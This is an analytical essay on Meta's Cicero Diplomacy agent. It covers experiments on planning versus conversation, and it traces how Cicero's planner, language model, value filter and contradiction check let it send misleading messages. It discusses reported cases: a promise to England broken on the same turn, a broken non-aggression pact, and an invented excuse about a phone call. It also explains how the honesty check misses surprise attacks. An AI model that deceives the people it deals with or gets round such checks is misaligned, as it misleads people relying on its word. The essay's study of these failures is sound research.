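Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments on Cicero in 2025 or 2026. The closest study, by largely the same team, is *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024), which turned Cicero into an adviser for human players. In 12 games with 41 players, each person was randomly assigned on each turn to receive advice on moves, advice on messages, both, or neither. Copies of Cicero also played in these games and won eight.

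Players gained the most centres on turns when they had advice on both moves and messages, and somewhat fewer with advice on moves alone. They did slightly worse than average without advice, and advice on messages alone seemed to do harm. This is roughly what one would expect if good messages help only when they support a good plan. But the effects were small. Having no advice, for example, was associated with a loss of about 0.05 centres per turn.

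Players also used little of the advice on messages. Beginners accepted 32.6% of the advice on moves but 6.3% of the suggested messages, and experienced players accepted 6.4% and 3.4%. Many wrote something similar in their own words, so these rates understate the influence of the advice. Still, messages that people mostly didn't send seem unlikely to have made them lose centres. The harm may be a chance result, or the suggestions may have distracted players from their moves.

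Other researchers have adopted this conclusion without retesting it. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which presents a way to test any language model on the full game, cites Wongkamjan and colleagues for the view that Cicero won mainly through better strategy, and infers that special training in communication may matter less than people thought.

Experiments with newer agents have produced conflicting results on whether talking helps. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), allowing negotiation in Diplomacy made the scores of OpenAI's o1 model much lower but made no significant difference to DeepSeek-R1's. In *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), which used a different game of conquest, language-model agents did worse when the researchers barred them from negotiating, and also when the researchers told them to deal with only one opponent. We can infer little about Cicero from either result, because these agents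 don't have a separate planner whose strength stays the same when the talking changes.

### Which hypotheses survive

These results give the least support to the idea that alliances depend mainly on social skill. The imitation agent wrote like a person but scored 4.5% among Ciceros, and writing four times as much did not raise its score. Even among partners that rewarded talkativeness, a talkative Cicero scored twice as much as an equally talkative imitation agent. Because these are final scores, some of the imitation agent's shortfall reflects badly placed units rather than lost allies, but that is unlikely to explain all of it.

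The evidence supports a weaker form of the planning hypothesis, in which planning accounts for most of Cicero's advantage over other players but conversation also matters. In the league, talking brought Cicero's orders closer to those of its allies, and losing all contact lowered its score with both kinds of partner. The tiny gain from sensible messages in the 180 games fits the hypothesis best, but players had the least need to talk in that setting.

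The evidence best fits some version of the product. Conversation helped the stronger planner more, and Gu's players did best with help on both. But the first result depends on partners that were easy to fool, and the second is small. One ability, predicting what other people will do, may also underlie both planning and persuasion. The silent Cicero in the simulated games could neither send messages nor learn from other players' messages, so we can't tell which loss lowered its score.

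Wongkamjan and colleagues planned to play another 5 to 10 games against people with Cicero's messages restricted to game actions. Wongkamjan's *publications* page lists two Diplomacy papers from 2025, but neither appears to report those games, since one is the study of advice and the other is about detecting deception. Ten games would be too few to show much anyway. A Cicero that usually wins 83% of its games would be expected to win about eight, and one that had dropped to 60% about six, a difference that could easily arise by chance. A convincing test would run the four-way comparison over hundreds of games with people, using a silent Cicero that can still read messages. It would also have to record how long each alliance lasted, which none of these experiments did.

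## How a system built to state its real plans can still mislead

Cicero bases each message on the orders it plans to submit at that moment. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* describes it as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". That is more accurate than Vice's report that its designers had made it "totally honest", because the design allows false or misleading statements in six ways. Few of these involve anything like a decision to lie.

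### A promise that was true when Cicero made it

Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and it submits the last plan of the turn. Mike Lewis, one of its makers, tweeted that its messages correspond to what it currently plans to do, but that "sometimes it changes its mind". *We need to talk about Cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses this defence at length.

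A rival's better offer can change the plan, but so can the promise itself. Suppose that Cicero, playing Austria, can either leave Italy alone or attack Venice. Peace is worth 0.17 to Austria. The attack is worth 0.20 if Venice is empty and 0.14 if Italy guards it. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Predicted chance that Venice is empty | Value of attacking | Value of peace | Cicero's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
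| Before they talk | 40% | 0.164 | 0.170 | Peace |
| After Cicero promises peace and Italy sends a friendly reply | 80% | 0.188 | 0.170 | Attack |

The promise matched Cicero's plan when Cicero sent it. But Italy's trust makes Venice a better target, and the small weight on keeping to the conversation usually doesn't offset a gain of 0.018.

No rule requires Cicero to tell Italy about the change, and its rules for starting a conversation don't cover withdrawn promises. If Cicero does write to Italy again, it bases the message on its plan to attack, but the value filter may discard any draft that reveals the plan.

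*We need to talk about Cicero* argues that this is too weak a standard of honesty. If someone agrees to share a flat but changes his mind after getting a job in another town, people expect him to tell his future flatmate promptly. Wongkamjan and colleagues also count an unannounced change of plan as deception, even without intent to deceive, because the listener keeps acting on the old promise.

### Why this isn't a search for lies

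A planner that searched for useful lies would treat messages as moves. For each possible message m, it would predict Italy's response and then look for the orders a that best exploit it:

score(m) = the highest value of u(a, Italy's response to m) over all a

Here u is Austria's expected score. Cicero's value filter fixes the planned orders, a*, before it compares messages:

score(m) = u(a*, Italy's response to m)

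In the example, a* is peace, so promising peace scores 0.17, the same as saying nothing. Under the first formula, the promise would score 0.188 and silence 0.17, so the planner would choose the promise in order to attack. Cicero ends up making the same attack, but finds it only when it recalculates after sending the promise.

Cicero's training didn't reward successful lies. The language model learned by imitating people, and the value function learned from practice games without messages. The honesty rule did have a loophole, and *We need to talk about Cicero* suggests that Cicero exploited it, but no part of the system had learned to search for loopholes.

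### Choosing the less revealing message

The value filter works differently once Cicero plans to attack. Then a* is the attack on Venice, and a draft scores well if it makes Italy more likely to leave Venice empty. The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* compares keeping such a plan quiet to not announcing "rock" in rock-paper-scissors. But the score doesn't measure whether a draft is true, so the filter treats a misleading reassurance and a tactful silence alike if they have the same effect.

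If three of the eight drafts reassure Italy and the filter discards three of the others, the chance of sending a reassuring draft rises from 37.5% to 60%. Cicero seldom uses the filter, which can't add a reassurance that the language model hasn't written. Still, filtering is the closest Cicero comes to choosing words because they mislead.

### Contradictions that pass the check

A separate check is meant to stop Cicero from promising peace when it plans to attack. It missed about a third of the contradictions in the researchers' test. If the final Cicero wrote contradictions as often as the early version in that test, just under 1% of the messages it sent would contradict its plan, or about one per game. Wongkamjan and colleagues' detector flagged broken commitments at a similar rate, but about half of those were false alarms. Missed contradictions could therefore explain many of the real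 broken commitments, even if Cicero didn't change its plans after making them.

The check may be weakest when the planned attack would be most surprising, because a draft message fails only if it lowers the predicted probability of Cicero's orders by more than half a percentage point. Suppose Austria and Italy have been friendly all game, so the model gives a probability of only 0.3% to the orders that include the attack. Even a flat promise of peace can't lower that by more than 0.3 points, so it passes. Such low probabilities are probably common, because each is for one exact combination of orders for all of Cicero's units. The researchers didn't report how well the check catches promises that hide a surprise attack.

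The check also ignores the other player's orders. In one test game, Cicero suggested that Italy move an army to Venice and later objected to the move.

### Promises about later turns

The check covers only the current turn's orders, so a promise to help next year easily passes it, even though that promise is based on imitating human players rather than on planning.

Meta's *Cicero AI negotiates, persuades and cooperates with people* gives a more flattering account, in which Cicero can work out that it will need a particular player later and plan how to win that player's favour. This is hard to reconcile with Bakhtin and colleagues' own statement that Cicero considered conversation only in terms of actions in the current turn.

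When the next turn begins, the planner starts again, and the old promise only slightly influences Cicero's choice. So if Cicero promises Italy help next spring and then doesn't give it, there is no clear answer to whether it ever meant to help, because it had never calculated whether helping would benefit it.

### Several conversations at once

In the fast league games, Cicero used a separate machine for its conversation with each player, and another to update its orders. The machine writing to Italy would restart its draft if Italy sent a new message, but not if Germany did. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero's messages could therefore be slightly out of date about its other conversations.

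Cicero took 10 to 30 seconds to write a message. It sent and received an average of 292 messages a game over 16 five-minute turns of negotiation, or about one every 16 seconds. One or two others would therefore typically arrive or go out while it was writing, and any of them could change the plan. To save time, Cicero reused the same intent for several messages when nobody had written to it in between.

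Cicero could promise to attack Bohemia with Italian support just after a message from Germany had led it to choose another move. But such a short delay can't explain a contradiction that lasts several minutes.

### Excuses, feelings and rumours

An intent contains only orders, so the language model is imitating people when it explains why Cicero was slow to reply or tells Italy what Turkey has been saying. Its statements may happen to be true, particularly those about Turkey, because the model can read Cicero's conversation with Turkey.

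The researchers' list of blocked phrases removed 10 of 1,330 unfiltered drafts in a sample from the league games. The list can't catch every invented excuse, and a false rumour about Turkey may contain no suspicious phrase. The value filter could even favour the rumour if the rumour made Italy more likely to attack Turkey and that helped Cicero.

### What each kind of error would leave behind

Several of these sources can produce the same broken promise, and the message and final orders alone are often not enough to tell which one did. A complete record of Cicero's intents, drafts and filter scores would usually make that clear.

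| What went wrong | Part responsible | What the records would show |
|---|---|---|
| The plan changed after the promise | Planner | The promise matches the intent behind it, but a later intent in the same turn is different |
| Cicero promised something for a later turn | Model of human conversation | The promise matches the forecast for that turn, or goes beyond it; Cicero never calculated its value |
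| The conversations were out of step | The separate machines | The plan had already changed when the message went out, but the message used the old intent |
| The value filter favoured a misleading draft | Value filter | Cicero rejected more revealing drafts because of their low scores |
| The language model invented an excuse or rumour | Language model | Nothing in the intent or Cicero's other conversations supports the claim |
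| The check missed a contradiction | Language model, then the check | The message contradicts the intent it was based on |

### Who wrote it, what made it false and who gained

People who argue about whether the planner or the language model "lied" may be answering different questions, because one part of the system may generate the words, another may make them false, and a third may benefit from the result.

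In the Venice example, the language model wrote the promise, and the planner made it false by changing the orders. The new orders also let Austria benefit from Italy's mistaken belief. The attack was worth 0.188 to Austria with the false promise in place, but it would have been worth 0.14 if an accurate warning had led Italy to guard Venice for certain. The mistaken belief therefore added 0.048. Researchers could estimate this gain for a real message by replacing the message with an accurate one and rerunning the planner's prediction for Italy.

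An invented excuse is different because the language model both writes it and introduces the falsehood. Cicero may still benefit next turn if the ally keeps cooperating, even though its planner never calculated that an excuse would help. When conversations are out of sync, perhaps nobody benefits. For example, Italy supports an attack on Bohemia that Austria no longer makes, and both waste a turn. A gain for Cicero is therefore weak evidence that any part of it chose the falsehood to produce that gain.

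*We need to talk about Cicero* argues that what happens inside the system matters much less than whether its words and moves together mislead another player and do them harm. That is a reasonable standard for judging the result, since Italy loses Venice either way. But fixing the problem requires knowing its cause. Training the language model on more honest messages would not stop Cicero from breaking a promise that was honest when it was sent.

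### Changing one part at a time

A swap test could measure how much each part of the system contributes to misleading messages. In the first half, researchers would hold the plan fixed by giving several language models the same position, conversation and planned orders, and having each write messages. One model could be Cicero's own, and another could be trained only on the "truthful" turns that Cicero's developers used for labelling. If the second model wrote fewer messages that contradicted the plan, the original model's training would be part of the cause.

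In the other half, the researchers would keep the messages the same and change the planner, for example to one that sticks with its first plan of the turn. They would then count how many promises the final orders broke.

Combining both changes gives four versions. Here are invented results, in broken promises per 1,000:

| | Cicero's planner | Planner that keeps its first plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero's language model | 10 | 4 |
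| Language model trained only on truthful turns | 8 | 2 |

If changing the planner prevents six broken promises with either language model, and changing the language model prevents two with either planner, then most of the problem would come from changes of plan. The value filter would have to be off in all four combinations of planner and language model, because it chooses among the language models' drafts and could hide a difference between the models.

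This test is clean only over a short stretch of play, because over a whole game different messages would bring different replies, which would change the plans. The language model and the planner also learned from the same human games, so replacing the language model still leaves some human habits of betrayal in the planner's predictions.

Andrew Goff told Vice that Cicero performs better when it doesn't lie, but none of the published comparisons includes a version that lies on purpose. The closest experiments measured other things. Brown and colleagues tested Cicero without intents and filters, but reported its score and not its honesty. Another version read messages without sending any, and averaged 13.7% against imitation agents. A version that also ignored incoming messages averaged about three points less, so most of the loss from removing all communication against these opponents came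 from not writing. Wongkamjan and colleagues replaced Cicero's messages with random ones, but left the planner free to respond to them.

### What outsiders can check

Meta released enough of Cicero for researchers to run a swap test in new games. According to the code's instructions, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, the planning and language code are in separate folders, and anyone can get the trained models by requesting a password. The release includes ready-made settings for Cicero and for an agent that only imitates people. Researchers can also record the intents during games, since Wongkamjan and colleagues took them directly from Cicero to measure persuasion. The main obstacle is probably the hardware, since Cicero ran on seven machines with eight graphics processors each in the league.

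The original league games are harder to investigate. The release includes game files and a way to display them, but the instructions mention no record of intents, rejected drafts or filter scores. A separate 52.7 MB archive for *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* is labelled as data for its figures and tables. Meta also invited researchers to apply for access to data.

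Someone without the original intents could run Cicero again on an old position to see what it plans, but the result would be only an estimate because the planner samples its options at random. The released files also leave out conversations with players who didn't consent to publication, which may have included the message that changed the plan.

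## Cicero's disputed messages traced to their source

The best-known accusation that Cicero lies comes from *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of AI systems that mislead people. Peter Park, an AI safety researcher at MIT, became suspicious of Meta's "very rosy language" about a game in which backstabbing is important, according to *Is AI lying to me?*, FinTech Weekly's copy of a Guardian article. He and his colleagues searched the game records Meta had released and concluded that Cicero was "an expert liar". The journal *Patterns* published a revised version of the survey in May 2024.

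The survey describes four incidents, and the supplement to the 2024 version adds two more examples of what it calls premeditated deception. Proving what produced each message would require a record of Cicero's intents, but Cicero's design makes some explanations much more likely than others.

| Incident | Likeliest source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| As France, Cicero plans an attack on England with Germany, then promises England its help | The language model imitated human plotters, and the message check missed the contradiction | Low |
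| As France, Cicero agrees on a demilitarised zone with England, then proposes to Germany that they attack England | The planner changed its plan | Moderate |
| As Austria, Cicero breaks a non-aggression agreement with Russia | The planner started afresh on a later turn | High |
| As France, Cicero says a ten-minute absence was a phone call with its girlfriend | The language model invented an excuse | Very high |

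### The promise to England

The hardest case comes from game 438141, in which Cicero played France and people played England and Germany. The dispute is about the North Sea. It borders London and Edinburgh, two of England's three home supply centres, so an enemy fleet there threatens both.

In the 2024 version, Park and colleagues say Cicero and Germany agreed on a "Sealion", a joint attack on England, and decided to invade the North Sea. Cicero then told England it would support an English move from the North Sea into Belgium. Once England was convinced, Cicero reported back to Germany. At the end of the turn, Cicero attacked Belgium instead of supporting England there.

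The 2023 version instead says that Cicero promised England it would defend them if anyone invaded the North Sea. Orders in Diplomacy all take effect at once, so players can't order a unit to wait and react. Cicero must have been offering either a support order that turn or help on a later one. If the offer was for later help, the promise came from a forecast of what people usually do, and Cicero had never calculated whether helping would be to its advantage.

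This explanation doesn't work for the promise about Belgium, which concerned the current turn and which Cicero broke on the same turn.

The separate conversation processes don't explain Cicero's messages to England well either. The machine writing to England could be using a plan up to about half a minute old, so it might have sent one promise based on the old plan just as Cicero and Germany were settling on the attack. But Cicero apparently had time to convince England before it reported back to Germany, which suggests a longer exchange.

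### Does the order of the messages prove a plot?

Park and colleagues conclude that Cicero never intended to keep its promise to England. They argue that it can't have just changed its mind, because it had already planned with Germany to betray England when it made the promise.

This would be a strong argument about a person. Someone who agrees to attack England and offers England help five minutes later is almost certainly setting a trap, because people's plans usually last from one conversation to the next. Cicero's plans may not last that long. It recalculated them after every message, and in an average league turn it sent and received about 18. Here is how its plan could have changed twice, with invented values for France's expected score:

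| What has just happened | Value of attacking England | Value of helping England | Cicero's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany agrees to a joint attack | 0.20 | 0.18 | Attack |
| England sends a friendly message | 0.20 | 0.21 | Help |
| Germany confirms its orders | 0.22 | 0.21 | Attack |

If Cicero promised England its help after the friendly message, the promise matched its plan at the time, even though it had already discussed the attack with Germany. The order of the messages rules out the simplest defence, that Cicero, playing France, was loyal to England until it received a better offer and changed sides, but Cicero could still have changed its plan twice.

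Two changes would take some luck, because the plan has to favour England when Cicero writes to England and Germany when it writes to Germany. A friendly message from either player makes cooperating with that player look better, so the timing wouldn't be pure chance. But the two options would have to be nearly equal in value, and that is probably not true of most plans to attack a neighbour.

Cicero's final orders are also odd for a carefully planned trap. If Belgium was empty, the French attack probably blocked the English fleet and left it in the North Sea, where a single German fleet couldn't dislodge it. France would have done more to clear the North Sea by letting the English fleet leave. But a supported German attack could still have succeeded, so the orders don't settle whether Cicero planned a trap.

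### How the language model could carry a plot between conversations

Another explanation requires less luck. When Cicero's language model writes to England, its input includes Cicero's conversation with Germany. The model was trained on messages written by people, and people who have just agreed to attack England often send England a reassuring lie. It could therefore have written what a human plotter would write next, without any part of Cicero calculating that the lie would work.

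The intent labels should have discouraged promises that contradicted Cicero's plans by pairing each promise in the training data with the orders it described. But if a human player plotted with Germany and then lied to England, the labelling model may have used the German conversation to predict the player's orders and labelled the false promise with the real attack. The language model would then have learned from that example to write friendly promises when the plan was to attack.

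The check for contradictions could fail for a similar reason. It rejects a draft message that makes Cicero's planned orders less likely according to a model. If that model's input also included the plot with Germany, a promise to England might not have made the attack less likely, because human plotters send such promises and then attack.

The value filter may also have made the false promise more likely to be sent, by rejecting drafts that would have made England suspicious. It can't have been the source of the promise, because it doesn't write messages.

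In The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, members of Park's team say that Cicero approached Germany first, with a plan to trick England into leaving itself open. The planner could have found the joint attack. But the intents it gives the language model can't include an instruction to trick anyone, so any talk of a trick must have come from the language model or the person playing Germany.

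Imitation therefore seems somewhat more likely than two changes of plan, but the evidence for either is weak. According to the reference list in the 2023 version, the record of game 438141 shows only Cicero's conversations with England, Germany and Russia. A message from Italy, Austria or Turkey could have changed the plan without appearing in that record.

Researchers could test the two explanations by rerunning Cicero many times from the moment before the promise. If it nearly always planned to attack, the promise probably contradicted its plan. If it often planned to help England, it would be more plausible that Cicero changed its plan twice. The missing conversations would make this test less reliable too.

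Park and colleagues also say that repeated deception helped Cicero win this game, which it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. That may be true, but the victory doesn't show it, because Cicero averaged twice its opponents' score across the league and nobody has replayed this game with honest messages to see whether it would have done worse.

### The demilitarised zone

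In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, an area that both sides promise to keep their units out of. It then quickly proposed to Germany that they attack England. Park and colleagues call this a betrayal but don't claim that Cicero was planning it when it made the agreement.

The simplest explanation is that Cicero changed its plan. If it had no orders to enter the zone that turn, its agreement matched its plan. The agreement may even have caused the change, as in the Venice example, because England is easier to attack if it keeps its fleets out of the zone.

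Cicero's design is also poorly suited to demilitarised zones. People usually intend these agreements to last several turns, but Cicero has nowhere to store a standing promise. Its planner can still read the agreement on later turns, but gives very little weight to Cicero's own past messages.

The proposal to Germany did not itself break the agreement, because Cicero could have attacked England outside the zone. England would have felt betrayed anyway, since a player who agrees to a demilitarised zone normally expects peace.

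Confidence is only moderate because the language model could have been imitating politeness when it accepted England's proposal, while the planner was already preparing an attack. The intent behind the acceptance would show whether this happened.

### Austria's agreement with Russia

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge University, drew attention to a game in which Cicero played Austria and a person played Russia. Cicero broke their non-aggression agreement by attacking. When Russia asked why, Cicero said it had expected Russia to take guaranteed gains in Turkey and then betray Austria.

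The attack is easy to explain, because Cicero's planner starts again each turn and an old promise has only a weak effect on its choice. If attacking Russia looked clearly better than peace, Cicero would attack, even if the agreement had seemed sincere when the two players made it.

Cicero's explanation of the attack has a different source. The planner estimates how likely Russia is to attack, and it may well have predicted a betrayal. But the language model doesn't receive the planner's reasons, so the explanation couldn't have been based on them. The model probably generated what people tend to write after a betrayal.

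The explanation could still have been true by coincidence. If researchers reran the planner and found that it had given a Russian attack a 60% probability, the message would have described a real reason for Austria's move, but at 5% it would have been false. Cicero has no component that can look back at a decision and report why it was made, although Park and colleagues present the message as Cicero explaining its own deception.

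### The girlfriend on the phone

Meta's servers went down for ten minutes while Cicero was playing France. When Cicero came back, another player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its "gf". Emily Dinan, one of Cicero's makers, published the incident.

No set of orders could have led the language model to write this message. The model had learned from people, who leave online games for personal reasons and often mention them when they return. The researchers' list of blocked phrases didn't catch the message.

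Park and colleagues suggest that the excuse may have helped Cicero by making it seem more trustworthy. An appendix to the 2023 version goes further, attributing the message to a goal of winning the game by building trust. Imitation explains the message just as well without assuming that goal.

If Cicero made excuses to build trust, it should have made more of them to players whose help it needed. If it was only imitating people, its excuses should follow human habits, whether or not they were useful. Counting the excuses in the released games would be a first step in testing these explanations, but nobody seems to have done it.

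Bakhtin and colleagues, who built Cicero, were also partly responsible for the false belief that it was human. They didn't tell players that a particular game included an AI until the research was over, although the website said in general terms that it took part in AI research. A truthful answer about the servers would have ruined their experiment.

### Were Meta's claims false?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but acknowledged in the same paper that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. At the earlier estimate of about one such message per game, that was about 40 of the 5,277 messages it sent in the league. "Largely honest" is a fair description of that record. Park and colleagues were looking for deception and didn't report how often it happened, so the incidents they found don't refute that description.

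But counting messages makes Cicero look more honest than an ally would consider it. Many messages in Diplomacy are greetings or small questions that don't affect who holds a supply centre. A player can be truthful in 99 messages and lie in the hundredth to set up the attack that decides the game. Cicero's honesty rule also doesn't cover keeping a promise after the plan changes, which is the kind of honesty an ally needs most.

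Mike Lewis's claim is harder to defend. He tweeted in 2022 that Cicero was designed to "never intentionally backstab" and that its messages correspond to actions it "currently plans to take". The full tweet describes how Cicero writes its messages, but Park and colleagues quote only the first part in their main text, which makes the claim sound broader than it was.

Even so, a backstab in Diplomacy is an attack on an ally, and Cicero's planner chose such attacks when they raised its expected score. If anything Cicero does counts as intentional, choosing its orders does. Lewis was roughly right about Cicero's messages but wrong about backstabbing, as most players would understand the term. Meta's project page, *AI GAMEPLAY*, has a video headed "Using honesty as a tactic", which is perhaps a better description, because a player can drop a tactic when it stops working.

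Park and colleagues overstate their case in places too. They say that Meta trained Cicero on a "truthful" subset of the data and treat the incidents as evidence that this effort failed, but Meta used that subset to train the labelling model, not the one that wrote the messages. In the 2023 version, they also accuse Meta of persuading the journal *Science* to publish the "falsehood" that it had built an honest AI, but the article claimed only that Cicero was largely honest.

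### Meta's reply in 2024

When the *Patterns* version came out, a Meta spokesperson told the Guardian that Cicero was "purely a research project" and that its models were trained solely to play Diplomacy. The spokesperson added that Meta had no plans to use the research in its products, according to the copy in FinTech Weekly.

In its reply, Meta addressed the worry that a deceptive system might reach the public, but didn't dispute any of the incidents or defend the earlier claims about honesty. Meta had been more ambitious in 2022, suggesting that similar technology could lead to assistants that teach people new skills over long conversations, or to video game characters that understand a player's motives.

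Park and colleagues had already argued that keeping Cicero inside a game doesn't remove the risk, because other developers can build on the research. They suggested an ethics board might have asked whether Meta should have used a cooperative game instead of Diplomacy. This is a reasonable question about choosing research projects, but it has little bearing on whether Cicero lied.

### Deception as a pattern of behaviour

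Whether these incidents count as deception also depends on the definition. Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others, as a means to some outcome other than saying what is true. They chose this definition to avoid having to show that an AI system has beliefs or desires. Instead, they look for a regular pattern of behaviour that creates false beliefs and makes sense as a way of reaching some other outcome, such as winning a game.

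The broken agreements fit this definition best. People trust Cicero's promises and leave themselves exposed, and the planner attacks if the opening is valuable enough. The same design would produce the same result in other games, so these cases are more than a run of accidents. The promise to England also fits if it was one of many, but a single case can't show a pattern. Park and colleagues admit in the 2024 version that "systematic" is subjective, and say they use their definition more as a guide than as a strict standard.

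The girlfriend message fits the survey's definition of deception less well, and whether it counts may depend on the version of the survey. In 2023, Park and colleagues listed imitating text among the outcomes that an AI system might pursue instead of the truth. Under that version, a false excuse copied from human habits could count as deception if Cicero made such excuses regularly. In 2024, they replaced "imitate text" with "achieve other strategic goals", and nobody has shown that the excuse served such a goal.

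A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), draws on research on animal deception to define AI deception as inducing false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit the system. The girlfriend message is a doubtful case under this definition too, because nobody knows whether Cicero gained anything from it.

Some critics reject this way of talking. *AI deception?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, objects that the *Patterns* survey and the news coverage of it credit chatbots with communicative intentions without seriously discussing the philosophical problems. The complaint is fair for some of the headlines but less fair to Park and colleagues, who explained in both versions of the survey why their definition doesn't require intentions and wrote an appendix on the subject for the 2023 version.

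### Deception as a reason for acting

Other definitions do require an intention. Under these definitions, Cicero must have sent the message partly to make England believe something false. It isn't enough that England came to believe it and that Cicero gained as a result. One test is whether Cicero would have sent the same message if it had predicted that the message would fool nobody.

The planner fails this test, even though it benefits most from other players' mistakes. It may attack Belgium because England falsely expects help, but the attack only exploits that belief, which an earlier message created.

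The language model that generated the message was trained to predict what a person would write next. It doesn't estimate whether England will believe a promise or what Cicero would gain from it, so it would presumably have generated the same promise if England were certain to ignore it. Nobody seems to have examined whether the model learned anything internally about why people tell such lies.

Of Cicero's components, the value filter comes closest to selecting a false message because of its likely effect on the recipient. In an invented example, Cicero is planning to attack England and the filter compares two drafts. A false promise scores 0.21 because England is likely to respond by lowering its guard, and a bland greeting scores 0.19. If England were certain to ignore the promise, both drafts would score 0.19 and the filter would not favor the promise.

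Even here, the filter scores a draft only by how England's predicted moves would affect Cicero, not by whether England's belief is true. A promise that works by fooling England therefore scores the same as a true statement that leads England to the same moves. According to Meta AI, the filter predicts those moves using Cicero's planning, which includes a prediction of what other players expect Cicero to do. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* distinguishes agents that learn to deceive by trial and error from agents that deliberately target another player's reasoning, and cites Cicero as an example of hiding information without an explicit model of the opponent. That understates Cicero's design, because the planner models both its opponents' likely moves and what they expect from Cicero.

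| | Does it fit Park and colleagues' definition? | Was the false belief a reason for the message? |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero as a whole | Yes for broken agreements; not shown for the girlfriend message | Not shown in any of the four incidents |
| Planner | Only as part of the whole, because it writes no messages | No; it exploits false beliefs that messages have already caused |
| Language model | Possibly, if imitating people counts as an outcome | Probably not |
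| Value filter | Yes, if it regularly favours misleading drafts, which nobody has measured | Partly, because it favours messages for their effect on the other player's moves |

One can still attribute an intention to Cicero as a whole. In their 2023 appendix, Park and colleagues discuss functionalism, the view that whether a system has a belief or goal depends on how it functions, not on what it is made of. On some versions of this view, a system has a goal if that goal best explains its behaviour. Someone who saw only the messages in game 438141 could reasonably conclude that Cicero wanted to trick England.

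Cicero's internal records could strengthen or weaken the explanation that it wanted to trick England. If it did, it should have been planning the attack throughout the exchange and should have preferred messages that made England easier to attack. If the recorded intents showed that it was planning to help England when it made the promise, two changes of mind would explain its behaviour better.

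## Judging whether an ally's promise is true

When Cicero promised to support England's move into Belgium, the person playing England could not see Cicero's intent. A player can judge such a promise by its wording, by what the other side would gain from breaking it, or by both. Cicero's planner uses both to predict moves, but it doesn't label any message a lie. Other researchers have built programs that try to detect lies or coming betrayals directly, and their results suggest how useful each kind of evidence is.

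### How betrayers write

Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, looked for warning signs of betrayal in 145,000 messages from 249 online games. They counted two players as friends if their orders showed repeated support in both directions over at least three turns, and counted a betrayal when a friendship ended in at least two hostile acts, such as invasions. They paired each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length at a similar stage of the game, and examined only messages from before the last friendly act, when the victim was still helping.

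Players who later betrayed an ally wrote more positively than players in similar friendships that did not end in betrayal. They also used fewer planning words, such as "next" and "thereafter", than their victims did. In one game, Austria told Germany that its proposal "sounds like a perfect plan", then immediately invaded German territory.

A program that used these and similar cues could tell friendships that would end in betrayal from lasting ones with 57% accuracy, compared with 52% for guessing. The data include only victims who were fooled, because a player who sees a betrayal coming stops helping or attacks first. Niculae and colleagues say the victims themselves performed at chance level, but that result follows from this selection of cases, so the program may not be any better than an attentive player.

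A second program was meant to identify the turn just before the last friendly act. Its F-score, which combines precision (the share of flagged turns that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases that are flagged), was 0.31. Only 14% of the turns were real cases, so a program that flagged every turn would have scored about 0.25.

The cues also change meaning over time. Over a whole friendship, betrayers were slightly more polite than their victims, but just before the betrayal they became less polite and their victims more polite. A player would need to know how close the betrayal was to interpret an ally's politeness, and that is what the player is trying to find out. *It Takes Two to Negotiate* (2023) identifies pronouns as another important marker of trustworthiness in Diplomacy, but warns that players can use such cues to deceive.

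Niculae and colleagues left out the positions on the board because they wanted to study language. Their results show that the wording contains some information, but not whether it would help a player who can already see the board. The age of a friendship is also informative, since friendships that had lasted two turns had a 35% chance of ending, compared with 23% for those that had lasted ten turns or more.

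### Which messages players called lies

The orders alone don't show which messages were lies. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) had senders in twelve games mark their own lies and recipients mark the messages they suspected. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, count 842 lies among the 17,289 messages, about 5%.

Recipients suspected slightly fewer messages than there were lies. Only 25% of the messages they suspected were lies, and they caught 20% of all lies. That is far better than picking messages at random, which would be right about 5% of the time. A neural network that used the conversation and the players' relative power did about as well as the recipients: 26% of the messages it flagged were lies, and it caught 17% of all lies. The comparison in *Should I Trust You?* doesn't include this network without the information about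 power, so it can't show how much that information helped.

In a rough sorting by keyword, only about a third of the lies concerned moves. Others were false excuses or declarations of friendship, and more than half fitted none of the categories. A player can check a promised attack against the board, but can't do the same with a claim to be busy.

### Estimating what an offer is worth

Wongkamjan and colleagues built a detector called CTRL-D for messages that ask another player to give a specific order. It first translates the message into the orders the sender requests and the orders the sender promises in return. It then uses Cicero's value function to estimate what would happen if the two players kept the deal or broke it.

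In one example, Austria tells its ally Italy that Turkey "will definitely attack me in Serbia" and asks for support to hold the province. Italy's unit in Trieste could give this support or attack Vienna instead. The danger is that Austria will attack Trieste, a supply centre.

CTRL-D calculates three differences. In the table, u is a player's expected score, with Italy's orders first in the brackets and Austria's second.

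| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bait: what Italy gains by agreeing if Austria keeps its word | u for Italy (support, hold) − u for Italy (attack Vienna, hold) | 0.054 |
| Switch: what Italy loses if it agrees and Austria betrays it | u for Italy (support, hold) − u for Italy (support, attack Trieste) | 0.102 |
| Edge: what Austria gains from Italy's agreement if Austria attacks | u for Austria (support, attack Trieste) − u for Austria (attack Vienna, attack Trieste) | 0.011 |

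An average player scores 0.143, so a betrayal would cost Italy a lot. But the offer may still be worth taking. If Italy agrees, it ends up either 0.054 better off than if it had attacked Vienna while Austria held, or 0.048 worse off (0.054 − 0.102). Suppose that refusing would leave Italy equally well off whatever Austria did. If Austria keeps its word with probability p, Italy should agree when:

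0.054p − 0.048(1 − p) > 0, so p > 0.47

These numbers tell Italy how much trust the offer requires, but Italy still has to estimate how likely Austria is to keep its word.

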